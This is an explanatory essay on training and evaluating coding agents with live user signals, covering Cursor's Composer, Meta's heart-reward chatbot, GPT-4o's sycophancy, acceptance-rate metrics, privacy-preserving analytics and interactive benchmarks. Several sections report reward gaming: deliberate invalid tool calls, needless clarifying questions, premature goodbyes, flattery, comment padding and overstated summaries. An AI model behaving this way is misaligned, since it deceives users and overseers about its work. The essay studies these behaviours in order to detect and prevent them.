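Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the changes are relative or absolute, and they give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. A percentage change in a length of time has to be relative, so the other two changes probably are too. If dissatisfied follow-ups started at 20% of turns, each version would need about 31,000 independent turns before a relative fall of 3.13% could be distinguished from chance. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so the fall may well be real, but at that starting rate it would mean only one fewer dissatisfied message in every 160 turns.

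It is less clear that the new version understood users better. Both user measures may have improved partly because it was about a tenth faster, since people complain about slow agents. The measures also resemble the reactions Cursor rewards, so their improvement shows mainly that the training worked as designed.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Suppose the reward is 1 for finishing a task and −1 for failing it. On a task with a one-in-five chance of success, a valid attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while an attempt with an invalid call gets 0 because it is discarded. Training therefore discouraged valid attempts at hard tasks but not invalid ones. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid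 calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

The flaw was in the rule for which examples to keep. SWE-chat similarly misses some of its worst sessions because they never reach a commit, but no model there is rewarded for avoiding commits. Cursor fixed its rule by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. That penalty can still be weak in a long session, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* notes that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward. For that later model, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

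Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Here the weakness was in the reward itself, part of which came from the edits the model made, so code that it never wrote couldn't be penalised. Let p be the probability that the user keeps an edit, and suppose that a kept edit earns 1, a discarded edit −1 and a question 0. The average reward for editing is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

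This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by asking, whether or not the request is ambiguous.

Suppose users make 70 easy requests, where they would keep 90% of the edits, and 30 hard ones, where they would keep 40%. If an agent edits on every request, users keep 75 of its 100 edits, a persistence rate of 75%. If it instead asks a question on every hard request, the rate rises to 90%, but users have only 63 edits they want and must answer 30 questions before they get any more.

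In this example the agent would keep editing for the easy requests. In Cursor's system, the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, and editing would have fallen steeply if left unchecked. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't explain how. One option would be to subtract a small penalty c from the reward for each question, so that asking has the higher expected reward only when p is below (1 − c) ÷ 2. A penalty of 0.4 would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

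That would reduce the number of questions but might not improve the choice of when to ask them. A precisely described bug can be hard to fix, and asking the user about it won't help. "Add pagination" is easy to carry out, but asking the owner of the recipe site what they meant would have prevented an infinite scroll they didn't want.

GitHub has had trouble with two different targets. It optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. When it trained a newer model with reinforcement learning, an early version padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

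### Hearts and thumbs in chatbots

The best-documented experiment on this problem comes from ordinary chat. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about one message in 1,000. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

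In an A/B test with a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Unlike Cursor, Han and colleagues report the baseline and the uncertainty. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 with the small weight and 1,280 with the larger one. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 7 to 187 extra hearts, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although the same person may have sent many of them.

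The chatbot's average score on Meta's own helpfulness measure also fell, by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In the most strongly trained version, the share of messages with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer could safely ask questions under Cursor's reward, but Meta's chatbot missed a chance to earn a heart when it asked one.

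The helpfulness reward didn't prevent this, partly because the researchers applied each reward to its own set of prompts. On the prompts used for the heart reward, a premature goodbye could score well without being graded by the helpfulness model. Han and colleagues suggest giving the heart reward only to responses that are also highly helpful.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update included several changes, one of which was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

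Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. But OpenAI's A/B tests also rely on thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

### Acceptance rate as a goal for staff

In companies that buy coding tools, it is the developers whose behaviour changes. Acceptance rate became popular with managers because the tools already report it. Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of GitLab, says in LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) that the metric also gave buyers a common way to compare products.

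Some companies have used the figures without turning them into targets. LeadDev's *AI coding trackers are here. Proceed with caution* (2025) describes how Todd Willms, an engineering director at Bynder, had heard both that his developers used Copilot a lot and that they didn't use it at all. A dashboard helped him decide that Copilot was worth paying for. Neither he nor Matt Fisher, his counterpart at Vimeo, was comfortable setting targets with such data.

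ChargeLab, which makes software for charging electric vehicles, set its team a goal of 6,000 accepted completions in a quarter, and the team reached it. The average developer in GitHub's 2022 data accepted 504 completions in four weeks, or about 1,640 in a quarter, so four people working as usual could have met the goal. Meeting it shows that the developers used the tool, but it is very little evidence that the suggestions were what they wanted.

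The clearest reports of gaming concern how much people use AI, not what they accept from it. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon shut down an internal AI leaderboard over "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use to score well, but still counts AI metrics for its engineers. DORA mentions reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above their company's average or climb its rankings.

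For acceptance rate itself, the evidence consists of warnings. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog tells LeadDev that developers under pressure might accept more suggestions just to look productive. LeadDev adds that some managers have set mandates for acceptance rate, but it doesn't name a company or describe a developer who cheated. Cheating would take little effort, since the average developer in GitHub's data could raise their rate from 27% to 35% by accepting about eight more suggestions each working day and immediately deleting them.

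Practitioners had other reasons for turning against acceptance rate in 2025 and 2026. Laura Tacho, in DX's *AI acceptance rate*, argues that it helped when companies were asking whether these tools worked at all and is still useful for evaluating them, but she compares using it as a performance measure to counting lines of code. By February 2026, Microsoft's *Measuring actual AI Impact for Engineering with Apache DevLake* (2026) was telling Copilot customers that their executives wanted to know about speed, reliability and code review instead. tianpan.co's *Accept Rate Is a Vanity Metric* (2026) objects that acceptance rate doesn't capture later rewrites and reverts.

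Developers are also uneasy about the monitoring. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports on a survey of 700 practitioners and managers commissioned by Harness, a software company, in which 54% of developers feared performance reviews linked to their use of AI. Asked what would make them more comfortable, 55% wanted data for improvement kept separate from data for judging performance. That separation would also protect the signal's value as evidence. GitHub's *Glossary* advises customers to look for improvement over time instead of setting fixed targets, but improvement also becomes a target if someone's bonus depends on it.

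If employees accept suggestions just to satisfy a manager and the vendor trains on those acceptances, the next model will learn from insincere approval.

### The case for training on live reactions

Cursor uses live reactions because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. The owner of the recipe site objects to infinite scroll because she can't reach the contact details at the bottom of the page, but a simulated owner would object only if the simulation's designers had thought of those details. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to earn more reward.

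Models can also game training signals that don't come from live user reactions. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that training on synthetic tasks led to reward hacking, which Cursor found with monitoring tools.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will object, so each exploit becomes a bug report. This is convincing for exploits that users notice, such as pointless questions, but it doesn't cover an overconfident closing summary, which would reduce complaints. They also say that improving a reward that captures what users want produces a better model by definition. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether persistence and complaints capture what users want.

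### Checking whether a gain is real

Several signals are harder to game than one if a trick that improves one of them makes another worse.

| Trick | What improves | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks questions to avoid risky edits | Share of edits that persist | Kept edits per request |
| Failed attempts drop out of the data | Average reward | Completed tasks as a share of all requests |
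| The model pads code with comments | Number of characters kept | Comments as a share of kept lines |
| Staff accept suggestions and delete them | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted code in the next commit |
| The agent overstates what it did | Complaint rate | A comparison of the request with the result |

Adding more user reactions won't help with the last row, because a user who believes the summary will keep the edit and not complain. A reviewer has to compare what the user asked for with what the agent built, on a random sample of turns from both versions, without knowing which version produced each turn. If the request is unclear, the reviewer also needs the user's account of what she meant. The company should keep the results out of training. If the reviewer finds that missed intent falls along with the signal, the improvement is probably real.

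Such a review can't confirm gains as small as Cursor's. If 15% of turns miss the user's intent, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that rate to about 14.5%, and reviewers would have to judge about 44,000 turns per version to distinguish the change from chance. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% would take only about 1,000 turns per version. Reviewing the combined effect of many updates therefore makes more sense than reviewing each one.

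Choosing between versions by their signal also optimises for that signal, even if no version is trained on it. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates for its edit-suggestion model over one summer before a later release was good enough to replace the old model. If thirty candidates were no better than the old model and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there would be a 53% chance that at least one did. Retesting the winner on new users would catch most such flukes.

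Small losses can build up too. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship about 34 versions of Composer in a week. If each version completed 0.2% fewer tasks than the one before, comparing the two would probably miss the change, but the week's total loss would be more than 6%. Cursor could detect this loss by keeping a small random group of users on an older version and comparing the newest version with it.

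## What privacy rules hide from the measurement

A reviewer who compares requests with results has to read users' prompts and code, which users or their employers may not allow. A count of undos is fairly safe to collect, but users' messages reveal far more about what they meant and are among the most sensitive parts of the log. The recipe site's owner wrote only that she wanted numbered pages, but another developer might paste a database password or a customer's complaint into the same text box.

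Companies and researchers handle this conflict in several ways, which differ in what they leave measurable.

| Arrangement | What analysts can measure | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Event counts without content | Rates of acceptance, undo and interruption | The reason for any event |
| Model-written labels, released only in aggregate | How common the more frequent reasons are | Rare reasons, and the chance to check a label against its session |
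| Randomised answers to one question | The rate of one event across many users | Individual answers and much of the precision |
| Public logs from volunteers | Whole sessions, including the user's words | Everyone who doesn't volunteer |
| No retention of prompts or answers | Whatever the product counted at the time | Any later reading of the text |

### Labels without transcripts

Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find patterns in conversations that its staff don't read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The tool then groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and analysts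 see only those that pass a final check for private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the analysts.

Suppose the set question is "Why did the user object?" and the model answers, for the pagination session, that the user wanted page numbers and got infinite scroll. Few people will have made that exact complaint, so it could appear only within a broader group, such as "the agent built a different feature from the one requested". If the program put it in a small group of its own, it would not appear in the results.

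Removing small groups to protect privacy may hide missed intents more often than other complaints, because unstated wishes vary more between users than complaints about slowness do. Suppose missed intent causes 400 of 1,000 interruptions, but only 160 of those fall into groups large enough to keep. If all 600 other interruptions are kept, missed intent will account for 21% of the published total (160 of 760) instead of 40%. A company could reveal the problem by publishing how many conversations it discarded. Anthropic's list of reasons for interruptions leaves 32% unexplained, and readers can't tell how much of this came from small groups.

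Clio recovers topics well. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. But a topic is usually plain from the text, whereas the site's owner never mentioned page numbers in her request. Tamkin and colleagues list the inability to fully capture intent as one of Clio's fundamental limitations, since what users want may differ from how they present it to the model. They mainly had in mind people who hide harmful aims, but the limit also applies to people who leave ordinary wishes unsaid.

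Clio's privacy protections also depend on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and showed that an attacker could sometimes extract private details from the published summaries. Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that a published result is nearly as likely with any one person's data as without it. *Urania* (2025) describes a system similar to Clio that meets this standard. Language models extract keywords, which the system then groups and counts with differentially private methods.

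Google's researchers used Urania for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of what people ask the company's image tool, Nano Banana, to make or edit. They couldn't view individual images or conversations. Summaries of requests show which kinds of picture people want, but a person or a model would have to look at a picture to judge whether it matched its request.

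### What Anthropic's researchers could not check

Privacy rules limit what even a company that owns the logs can check. In the February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the researchers couldn't verify Claude's labels by reading the sessions. Anthropic compared the labels with internal data where it could, and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in an agent's action, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat their figures for human involvement as upper limits.

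Anthropic published no such error rates for the reasons behind interruptions, and they could change the results considerably. Claude attributed 32% of interruptions to missing context or corrections. If it recognised 95% of these cases but also wrongly included 20% of the others, the screening-test correction from earlier gives a true share of (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 16%. If it recognised 70% and wrongly included 5% of the others, the true share would be 42%.

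With public transcripts, outsiders can check such labels and investigate questions that couldn't be answered from the original logs. Baumann and colleagues, for example, ran a check that would be impossible with only a table of totals. They sampled 100 deletions of agent-written code in SWE-chat and looked for the deleted code in the commits. In 92 cases it had not reappeared in any form, which suggests that they rarely counted rewritten code as discarded when they calculated survival rates.

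Anthropic's data from its public API has a different gap. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, each with the conversation up to that point, so Claude could see earlier complaints. But they had no reliable way to link a call to later requests, and any undo or pushback comes after the action it concerns. A customer's staff may also review the agent's work in their own software, where Anthropic can't see it.

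Sampling individual calls also gives long jobs more weight. A session with 200 tool calls is 20 times as likely to supply a given call in the sample as a session with ten. If the user complained early in the long session, the complaint would be in the history of nearly every later call, so an analyst counting calls with a complaint in their history could count it many times. Anthropic calls for methods that group requests into sessions without weakening privacy.

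In spring 2026, three outside groups designed and ran their own studies through Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) names them as a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside researchers can now choose some of the questions, but they can't reread a doubtful session because the tool shows only aggregates.

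### Adding noise to each answer

With local differential privacy, the product adds noise to users' answers on their own computers before sending them, so users don't have to trust the company with their true answers. The simplest method is randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. Google's Chrome browser has used a tool based on it to detect security problems (*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, 2018).

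Suppose a company chooses one agent edit per user and asks "Did the user undo this?" The program on her computer knows the answer. It reports the truth with probability p and the opposite otherwise. A privacy parameter ε sets the value of p:

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

If ε is 1, p is about 0.73. Someone who undid the edit is then about 2.7 times (exactly e times) as likely to report "yes" as someone who kept it. A smaller ε brings this ratio closer to 1, which gives more privacy.

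If r is the share of users whose computers report "yes", the company can estimate the true undo rate u with the formula in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025):

u = (r − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

The screening-test correction applies again, with p as the sensitivity and 1 − p as the false-signal rate. Here the company knows both values exactly because it chose p.

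Suppose 500 of 10,000 users undid the edit, a rate of 5%. About 366 of them will report "yes", and so will about 2,555 of the 9,500 who kept it. The company sees a "yes" rate of 29.2% and calculates (0.292 − 0.269) ÷ 0.462, which gives 5%. Only one "yes" in eight is true, so a single report is weak evidence about the person who sent it.

The estimate is right on average but much less precise. Without the noise, its variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n, or 0.0475 ÷ n, where n is the number of users. According to *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022), randomised response adds

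e^ε ÷ (n(e^ε − 1)²)

which is 0.92 ÷ n when ε is 1. The total is about 0.97 ÷ n, so the company needs about 20 times as many users for the same precision. With 10,000 users, the 95% margin grows from 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

| Privacy parameter (ε) | Chance of a true answer | Extra users needed for a 5% undo rate | Extra users needed for a 46% pushback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 83 times as many | 17 times as many |
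| 1 | 73% | 20 times as many | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 4.8 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| 4 | 98% | 1.4 times as many | 1.1 times as many |

Privacy noise obscures rare signals the most, because it stays the same size however small the true rate is. An A/B test would normally need about 8,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in undos from 5% to 6%. With ε at 1, it would need about 153,000. A large vendor could run a test that size, but most companies could not.

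The noise grows again when the company uses undos to estimate how often edits miss the user's intent. Suppose an audit has found that users undo 40% of edits that miss their intent and 2% of other edits. An undo rate of 5% then implies that 7.9% of edits missed the user's intent. With 10,000 users, the margin of error on that estimate is 1.1 points without randomised response and 5.1 points with it, even if the audit's two rates are exact.

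Collecting more answers from the same people weakens their privacy. If the program reports on 30 of a developer's edits with fresh randomness each time, the noise starts to average out and her total privacy parameter can reach 30. A company with millions of edits from 10,000 developers may therefore have only 10,000 usable answers at the privacy level it promised.

If users trust the company with their true answers, it can add noise to the total instead of to each answer. With ε at 1, a standard method would typically change the count of 500 undos by only one or two. Most of the error that randomised response adds therefore comes from protecting users from the company itself.

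### Who agrees to publish

SWE-chat and the SpecStory collection include users' words, but only from developers who chose to publish them. Baumann and colleagues describe their contributors as early adopters and note that the data doesn't cover companies' private code. Agents could do worse on that code if it is old and undocumented, or better if the internal libraries are well organised. Tang and colleagues add that weaker agents are underrepresented in their logs.

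A simple formula shows why more volunteers may not solve the problem. Let c be the share of users who publish their sessions, mᵥ their rate of missed intent, and mₙ the rate among everyone else. The average over all users is c·mᵥ + (1 − c)·mₙ, so the volunteers' rate differs from it by

(1 − c)(mᵥ − mₙ)

Suppose 1% of users publish their logs, and agents miss the intent in 10% of those users' turns and 16% of everyone else's. The miss rate in the published logs would be 10%, while the true average would be 15.9%. If ten times as many people published and the two rates stayed the same, the gap would shrink only from 5.9 points to 5.4. The noise in randomised response shrinks as the number of users grows, and a product that includes everyone has no consent bias. Randomised response from all users could therefore give a better estimate of how common undos are than exact transcripts from a few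 volunteers.

Volunteers may also react differently to a miss. People who share every session for others to inspect may check the agent's work more carefully than most, so a larger share of misses would draw pushback. They may also write fuller requests because strangers can read them. The public logs are still very useful for learning how agents misread requests, since examples like the pagination case are instructive even if the sample isn't representative.

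### Data terms and the missing companies

Vendors' terms exclude much of the same work. Under the Copilot rules that GitHub introduced on 24 April 2026, it uses interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train and improve its models unless the user opts out. The data includes prompts, the surrounding code, outputs that users accepted or modified, and thumbs ratings. GitHub doesn't use such data from its Business and Enterprise plans or from enterprise-owned repositories.

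GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it expects individual users' data to help with a wider range of work. But those users' projects may differ a good deal from the ones that companies pay for. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use university-managed licences for Copilot on university-owned code, unless they turn off training on a personal plan and get written approval first. Nearly all work on that code is therefore outside the data GitHub trains on.

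The exclusion applies to training, so events can still be counted. GitHub gives its business customers reports on how their staff use Copilot, and companies can collect further telemetry from coding agents on their own systems. An employer with the right permissions could compare prompts with results. Few employers would publish what they found, so outside researchers would still know little about how well agents understand people in large companies.

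The default setting also affects who appears in the data. An opt-in dataset contains people who chose to join, while a dataset collected under GitHub's opt-out rule contains people who left the setting alone, including some who never saw it. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement stays out. If a vendor changes its default, a signal rate can change because the log covers different people.

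GitHub's users can also ask it to delete their data. If a team had only last year's totals left after the messages were deleted, it could still compare them with this year's, but it couldn't relabel the old messages with a better LLM judge. If the old judge missed a third of the complaints and the new one misses a tenth, a steady rate of complaints will seem to rise by 35%. The team can avoid this by running both judges on new messages for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

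### When the user is an employee

A log that shows how often an agent misread a developer's requests also shows when she started work, how often she changed her mind and how long she took to check the result. Her employer could use it to evaluate her as well as the agent.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts how companies reuse personal data. They may collect it only for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. A count of undos attached to a developer's account is personal data even if the log contains none of her code. An employer who collected that count to choose between two agents may therefore be barred from using it in her performance review. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act also gives works councils, which represent employees, a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance.

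An employer can reduce the risk by keeping only team totals, but these hide differences between people that affect the estimate. Suppose an agent misses the intent in 10% of turns for two developers, one of whom objects to 60% of misses and the other to 20%. If they do equal amounts of work and never object without cause, the team objects in 4% of turns. If the first developer is replaced by someone who objects as rarely as the second, the rate falls to 2%, although the agent is no better. Keeping each person's counts under a random code would let an analyst see that the team had changed, but in a team of five, colleagues might easily work out whose code is whose.

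### What redaction removes

Publishing a transcript usually means removing parts of it. Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran Microsoft's Presidio over the text to find personal details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and TruffleHog to find credentials such as passwords to online services and the addresses of databases. They also left out all images that users had attached to their prompts.

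Redaction rarely affects how a message is labeled. "No, I meant numbered pages", for example, contains nothing to redact. But redaction can mislead a reader when it removes the detail that the user and the agent disagreed about. Suppose the site's owner tells the agent to use the database at one address and later tells it to use the database at another. She has changed a requirement, so the agent did nothing wrong. If the same placeholder replaces both addresses, she seems to be repeating an instruction that the agent ignored, and a reader will probably label it a missed intent. Numbered placeholders would prevent this error by showing that the addresses differ without revealing them.

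Programs that look for names to redact also make mistakes. On a recipe site, one could easily remove "Benedict" from "eggs Benedict", and a reader might then be unable to tell which recipe the owner had wanted listed under breakfast.

Missing images matter more for work on user interfaces, where developers push back after 74% of prompts. In one SWE-chat example, an agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot showing that the feature is still broken. Without the screenshot, a reader knows the user was dissatisfied but may not be able to tell whether the agent misunderstood her or wrote faulty code.

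Copyright licences can also hide evidence. Tang and colleagues released their labels for all 16,118 breakdowns and enough data to reproduce their totals, so other researchers can recalculate the share of misread intent for the whole collection. But they withheld quotations from projects whose licences don't clearly permit republication, and they redistribute no raw chats. The release therefore lets researchers check the labels against users' words only for projects with permissive licences.

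## Using field signals to check and calibrate offline benchmarks

Companies can't run a live experiment for every change to a model, so they still rely on offline benchmarks for many decisions. Field signals can improve those benchmarks in three ways. Benchmark builders can draw tasks from real sessions, so that the requests are as short and vague as the ones people type. They can base scoring criteria on what users corrected, which captures requirements nobody wrote down at the start. They can also test whether models that score well offline do well with users. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a benchmark with very realistic tasks may still predict little about real use.

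### Useful code that failed its tests

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues measured the gap between test results and what programmers find useful (*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, 2023). They recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and analysed the ratings of 46. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. Each programmer saw a model's code next to a correct solution and rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point, on a scale from 1 to 5.

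Programmers rated the usefulness of 290 pieces of generated code. They rated 75 of the 77 pieces that passed their tests as at least somewhat useful, along with 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). A benchmark that counted only passed tests would therefore have given no credit to 90 of the 165 useful pieces (55%). Usefulness had a correlation of 0.62 with passing the tests and 0.48 with similarity to the correct solution. When Dibia and colleagues gave failed code partial credit for similarity, the correlation with usefulness rose to 0.70.

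The 42% is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers chose a third of the problems because the largest model's code had failed on them but closely resembled the correct solution. The programmers could also see the correct solution, which makes faults easier to find. Usefulness, like perceived productivity in GitHub's survey, also isn't the same as intent fidelity.

These ratings were opinions about assigned exercises. Copilot Arena (2025) instead ranked models by which of two completions users chose. Like the paired search results discussed earlier, this method largely cancels out differences between users, but it can't show whether either completion was what the user meant.

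### CursorBench

*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark for coding agents. Its tasks come from sessions by Cursor's engineers. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it, pairing a real request with code a developer kept. Many tasks use private code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Cursor updates the benchmark every few months.

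The task descriptions are deliberately short because developers' requests are often vague. Jain argues that public benchmarks handle vagueness badly, since they either penalise valid solutions that their tests don't allow for or add requirements that no user had. Cursor has AI agents grade the solutions instead. The agents then have to deal with the vagueness, for example by deciding whether infinite scroll is a valid answer to "add pagination". Jain describes the grading as reliable but doesn't report how often the agents agree with the developers who made the requests.

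Like SWE-chat, tasks built from commits leave out requests whose results the developer threw away. Those requests matter more for a benchmark of intent fidelity than for most other benchmarks.

Cursor also compares models on live traffic, partly to catch changes that pass an offline grader but make the product worse for developers. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and learned that the tool mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large codebases. According to Jain, CursorBench rankings track developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. This is plausible because the tasks and the live signals come from the same product. Jain supports the claim with a chart, but in the text he describes the online measure only as a set of signals about interaction and output quality. He doesn't name the signals there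 or give a correlation, number of models or margin of error, so readers can't judge from the text how close the match is.

Cursor also uses the benchmark to promote its own models. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* reports a score of 61.3 for Composer 2, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports 63.2% for Composer 2.5 on a later version of the benchmark. Jain warns against comparing scores across versions, so the second gain may not be real. Cursor trains Composer on live reactions, so the model may have learned habits that specifically suit this product and its users. Composer could then serve them better while its score overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

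Cursor does disclose at least one conflict of this kind. According to LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results, Cursor marks the scores of xAI's Grok 4.5 as having a training-data advantage. On CursorBench version 4.1, Cursor lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4% and none of its own Composer models in the top ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

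### Why recorded replies don't fit a new agent

A benchmark with one request per task leaves out corrections, in which users often explain what they meant. But simply replaying the recorded messages to a new agent doesn't work, because each message responds to what the old agent did. If the new agent builds numbered pages for the recipe site from the start, the owner's complaint about infinite scroll makes no sense.

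Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore use a language model to play the user. They differ in how much they take from real sessions.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and keeps the original scoring. Only the simulated user's behaviour comes from field data. Modelled on SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers", this user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time. The two strongest models solved about half of the tasks when given the full specification at the start, but only about a quarter when the requirements arrived gradually. *SWE-Journey* (2026) takes a similar approach, using longer, synthetic tasks and four types of user drawn from real interactions.

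Misunderstanding explains only part of the drop from a half to a quarter. When GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of failed runs, technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, while misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user never passed on a requirement the agent needed.

The results also depend on which model plays the user. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. With GPT-5.5 as the user, GPT-5.5 solved 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%. With only 75 tasks, gaps of this size could be chance, but a developer choosing between the two agents by score would have picked a different one in each case.

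*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took both its tasks and its scoring criteria from real sessions. It turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat. The simulated user is given the original user's later requests and the conditions under which they were made, and sends a message only when those conditions arise. Before any agent is tested, another model turns each session into a list of weighted goals, which can include requirements the user added during the session. For the recipe site, one goal could be that visitors can choose a page by number, although the opening request didn't mention numbers.

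Criteria taken from sessions can have other problems. The code from the original sessions passed on only 78% of the 93 tasks for which Wu and colleagues could extract it. About a third of the goals it missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, and can't be checked from the finished files. The filters also kept only sessions with clear goals and outcomes that could be checked locally. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers few ambiguous or open-ended tasks. It therefore leaves out many of the requests that agents are most likely to misread.

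### SWE-WhatIf's model of the user

The simulated user in SWE-Together can decide when to speak but must keep to the content and order of the recorded messages. *SWE-WhatIf* replaces the messages with an intent model, which lists what the user wanted, how to tell whether she got it, and what led her to ask. Three AI agents build it by drafting, reviewing and revising. For the recipe session it might look like this:

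| Intent | Criteria | When the user raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered pages for the recipe list | Visitors can choose a page by number and reach the bottom of every page | In the opening request |
| No new code libraries | The project uses the same libraries as before | When the agent starts to install one |

After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks the agent's work against the criteria and conditions, and a program updates the status of each intent. The wish to avoid new libraries stays blocked until the agent tries to install one, so the simulated user never mentions it to an agent that doesn't try. The simulated user also gives up on a request if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns. Finally, a language model chooses what to ask for and writes the next message in the original user's style, copying habits such as message length and whether she says "please".

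Across 89 sessions, the intent models contained 491 intents. Only six included a condition under which the user would drop the intent, so simulated users rarely change their minds about a request. The models also leave out anything the user did outside the conversation, such as when the site's owner deleted leftover scrolling code by hand.

A replay's score combines the result with the effort it took from the user:

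score = s·(n_real + 1) ÷ (n_sim + 1)

Here s is the percentage of goals met, not the sensitivity of earlier sections. The numbers of messages after the opening request are n_real in the recorded session and n_sim in the replay. The site's owner sent two such messages, so n_real + 1 is 3. Three new agents might then score as follows:

| What the new agent does | Goals met | Simulated messages | Score |
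|---|---|---|---|
| Builds infinite scroll and needs four corrections | 100% | 4 | 100 × 3 ÷ 5 = 60 |
| Asks which kind of pagination she wants | 100% | 1 | 100 × 3 ÷ 2 = 150 |
| Builds numbered pages with faults that the simulated user overlooks | 60% | 0 | 60 × 3 ÷ 1 = 180 |

The agent with the worst result gets the highest score because the user didn't complain about its faults. This should happen less often with a simulated user than with a real one, because the simulated user reads every command and its output. It can still happen, because one model plays the user and another judges the goals, and the two can disagree. The two parts of the score are more informative separately. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.6 in the published comparison and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.0, but they met almost the same share of goals (65.3% and 65.1%), so nearly all of the difference comes from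 the number of messages.

### Does the simulated user behave like the real one?

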